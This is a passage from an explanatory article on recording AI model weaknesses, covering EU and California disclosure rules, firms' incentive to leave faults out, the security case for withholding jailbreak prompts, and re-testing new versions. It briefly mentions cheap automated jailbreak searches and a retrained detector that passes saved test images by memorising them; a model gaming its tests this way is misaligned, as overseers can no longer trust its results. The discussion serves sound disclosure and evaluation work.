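| Developers of general-purpose models | Technical file for the authorities, on request | How they tested the model, and the results | Since 2 August 2025 |
| The same developers | Information for companies that build the model into products | Enough to understand its capabilities and limitations | Since 2 August 2025 |
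| Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Additions to the technical file | Detailed test results, and the method for identifying limitations | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Providers of high-risk systems | Technical file and instructions for use | Limits of performance, and circumstances that may reduce accuracy or cause harm | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

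Systemic risk here means a danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers who released a general-purpose model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's original dates for high-risk systems.

The rules for high-risk systems come closest to requiring a list of weak points. A provider has to report known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. For example, if a recruitment system ranks older applicants less accurately, the provider should state this in the instructions for employers. For general-purpose models, the law requires only enough information for a "good understanding" of limitations, which leaves much to the developer's judgement. It does not require sample sizes, causes or the exact conditions of failure.

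Most of these documents are not public. A developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data, but the summary describes how the company made the model. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two documents in the table unless they pose a systemic risk.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of general-purpose models one way to show that they comply. Its standard documentation form deals mostly with the model's architecture, training, data and energy use, so it also mainly records how the model was made. Under a separate chapter, developers of models with systemic risk send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added.

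Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The summaries must include the results and describe the role of outside evaluators. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Developers do not have to include ordinary faults, such as inventing the titles of research papers, although most users are far more likely to encounter those.

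### The incentive to leave faults out

Developers who fill in these forms are describing their own work, and several participants in the IBM study were uneasy about recording facts that reflected poorly on their data or tests. Most assumed that questions about bias did not apply to their models, even when the researchers' follow-up questions showed that they might. Many knew little about how bias could arise, so they were not necessarily hiding anything.

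A company can also lose customers by disclosing weaknesses. If two suppliers sell equally good detectors, and one lists 12 weaknesses while the other lists none, a buyer who cannot test the detectors may prefer the second. Arnold and colleagues compare this to the "market for lemons", an economist's term for a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Sellers of good products then gain little from their quality and may leave the market.

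Arnold and colleagues expect documentation to help solve the problem, because customers will come to trust suppliers who provide it. That works only if buyers can tell a thorough record from a flattering one. Standard questions would make missing answers easier to notice. They also argue that suppliers should not choose their own measures and test conditions, since they may pick ones that make the service look good.

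Evidence on whether model cards affect demand is limited. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that previously had very short cards or none, and compared their downloads with those of similar models over the following three weeks. Among 16 of the models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. Among the other 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger group, but the three weeks for the smaller group also included Thanksgiving. The experiment gives no sign that detailed cards drive users away, but it did not compare candid cards with flattering ones, so it offers only limited reassurance to a supplier whose card lists many weaknesses.

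Wan and colleagues note that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of their transparency index. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have no strong reason to aim for a high one. Laws can raise the minimum level of disclosure, but developers can meet vague requirements without giving details.

The record may work better if someone other than the model's developers writes it. Hind and colleagues describe financial companies in which people who did not build a model write about 100 pages on it for regulators. Those writers have less reason to protect the model's reputation, and they know who will judge the document and by what criteria. The expense is easier to justify for a model that decides who gets a loan than for a hobbyist's experiment. Mitchell and colleagues say that a model card is only as reliable as the people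 who write it, and recommend outside audits as well.

In his introduction to Mozilla's report on open models, Raffi Krikorian, the company's chief technology officer, writes, "A case that hides its weak points is an advertisement." The same is true of a model card that lists no weaknesses, and an experienced buyer should be suspicious of it.

### The security case for secrecy

Some developers have a better reason to withhold information. In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) proposes adding a security section to model cards, covering likely attacks, existing protections and security test results. But she warns that attackers could read it too, especially when anyone can download the model. Publishing the exact prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a poison, for example, would do more harm than good.

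Supporters of disclosure usually reply that determined attackers will find the weakness anyway, and that secrecy keeps honest users from protecting themselves. Automated searches have made the first claim more plausible, since a test with a tool such as ProbeLLM costs less than ten cents. But a published method still saves skilled attackers some work, and it gives unskilled ones something they might never have found.

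Software companies deal with a similar problem by fixing a security hole before they publish the details. That is harder with a trained model. Correcting one line of code may close a hole in a program, whereas retraining can take weeks and may leave part of the weakness in place. Copies of an open model also remain on other people's computers after its developer releases a better version. Waiting for a fix before publishing could therefore keep some weaknesses secret for years.

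Developers can usually publish a weakness without the prompts that expose it. An entry could state that long conversations make the model more likely to give dangerous chemical advice, give the failure rate and recommend a filter. Hind and colleagues suggest labelling each fact so that readers see only what their access rights allow. A regulator could then read the prompts while the public sees the summary. Companies already give some users more access than others. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users.

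Developers could abuse this arrangement by labelling every embarrassing fault a security matter. California's law partly guards against this. It lets developers remove details from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and justify the removal as far as those concerns allow. Many weaknesses also pose no security risk when published, such as Gemma's misreading of a function with the parameters "max" and "min".

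### Keeping the record up to date

An entry describes one version of a model. Any change in training can alter any of the model's behaviour, so a new version may have lost an old weakness, kept it or acquired a different one. Mitchell and colleagues show this with Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity. Some users discovered that version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Its developers then changed the training, and version 5 treated different identity terms much more equally. A card for version 1 would mislead anyone using version 5, although the service has the same name.

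Developers release new versions of their models quickly. In November 2026, PYMNTS reported that the lead in a ranking of top models had changed hands "again", with Claude Fable 5.2 passing Gemini 4 Carbon. A developer who needs months to document a model may finish after most users have switched to its successor.

Rechecking old entries is faster than starting from nothing, provided that the developer has kept the test cases:

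1. Mark every entry as "not yet checked" for the new version.
2. Run the new version on the saved cases.
3. Run it on fresh cases that meet the same conditions.
4. Compare the failure rates, with their margins of error, and mark each weakness as fixed, reduced, unchanged or worse.
5. Search again for weaknesses that the old version did not have.

The third step guards against fixes that only appear to work. Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector add the 300 rainy-night images to its training data. The new version misses only 5% of the pedestrians in those images but 30% in new rainy-night images. It has partly memorised the old images, and the weakness is still there. The old entry should stay available because some cars will keep running version 2.3.

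Many people use a version of a model that someone else has trained further, rather than the original. Horwitz and colleagues propose a map that links each model to the one it came from, so that users can look up faults in its ancestors. A fault found in an ancestor is only suspected in the later model until someone tests for it, since the further training may have removed it. Users cannot look up the ancestors of most models, because fewer than 30% of those on Hugging Face have a documented parent.

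Some weaknesses appear only when people use a model. Suppose 12 drivers report that their cars did not brake for a cyclist with a shiny backpack. Developers can't calculate a failure rate from these reports because nobody counted the cyclists for whom the cars did brake. They therefore need to recreate the situation, test the detector on a few hundred images with and without such backpacks, and write an entry with the measured failure rate. They should also add the images to the saved cases and test every later version on them. If they can't reproduce the failure, they can record it as unconfirmed, which would help anyone who later receives a similar report.

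The EU AI Act makes part of this compulsory. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have to record serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, their providers will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, and less if someone has died. Signatories to the code of practice also normally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. All of these reports go to the authorities, so a developer who wants users to learn about a new weakness also has to add it to the public card.
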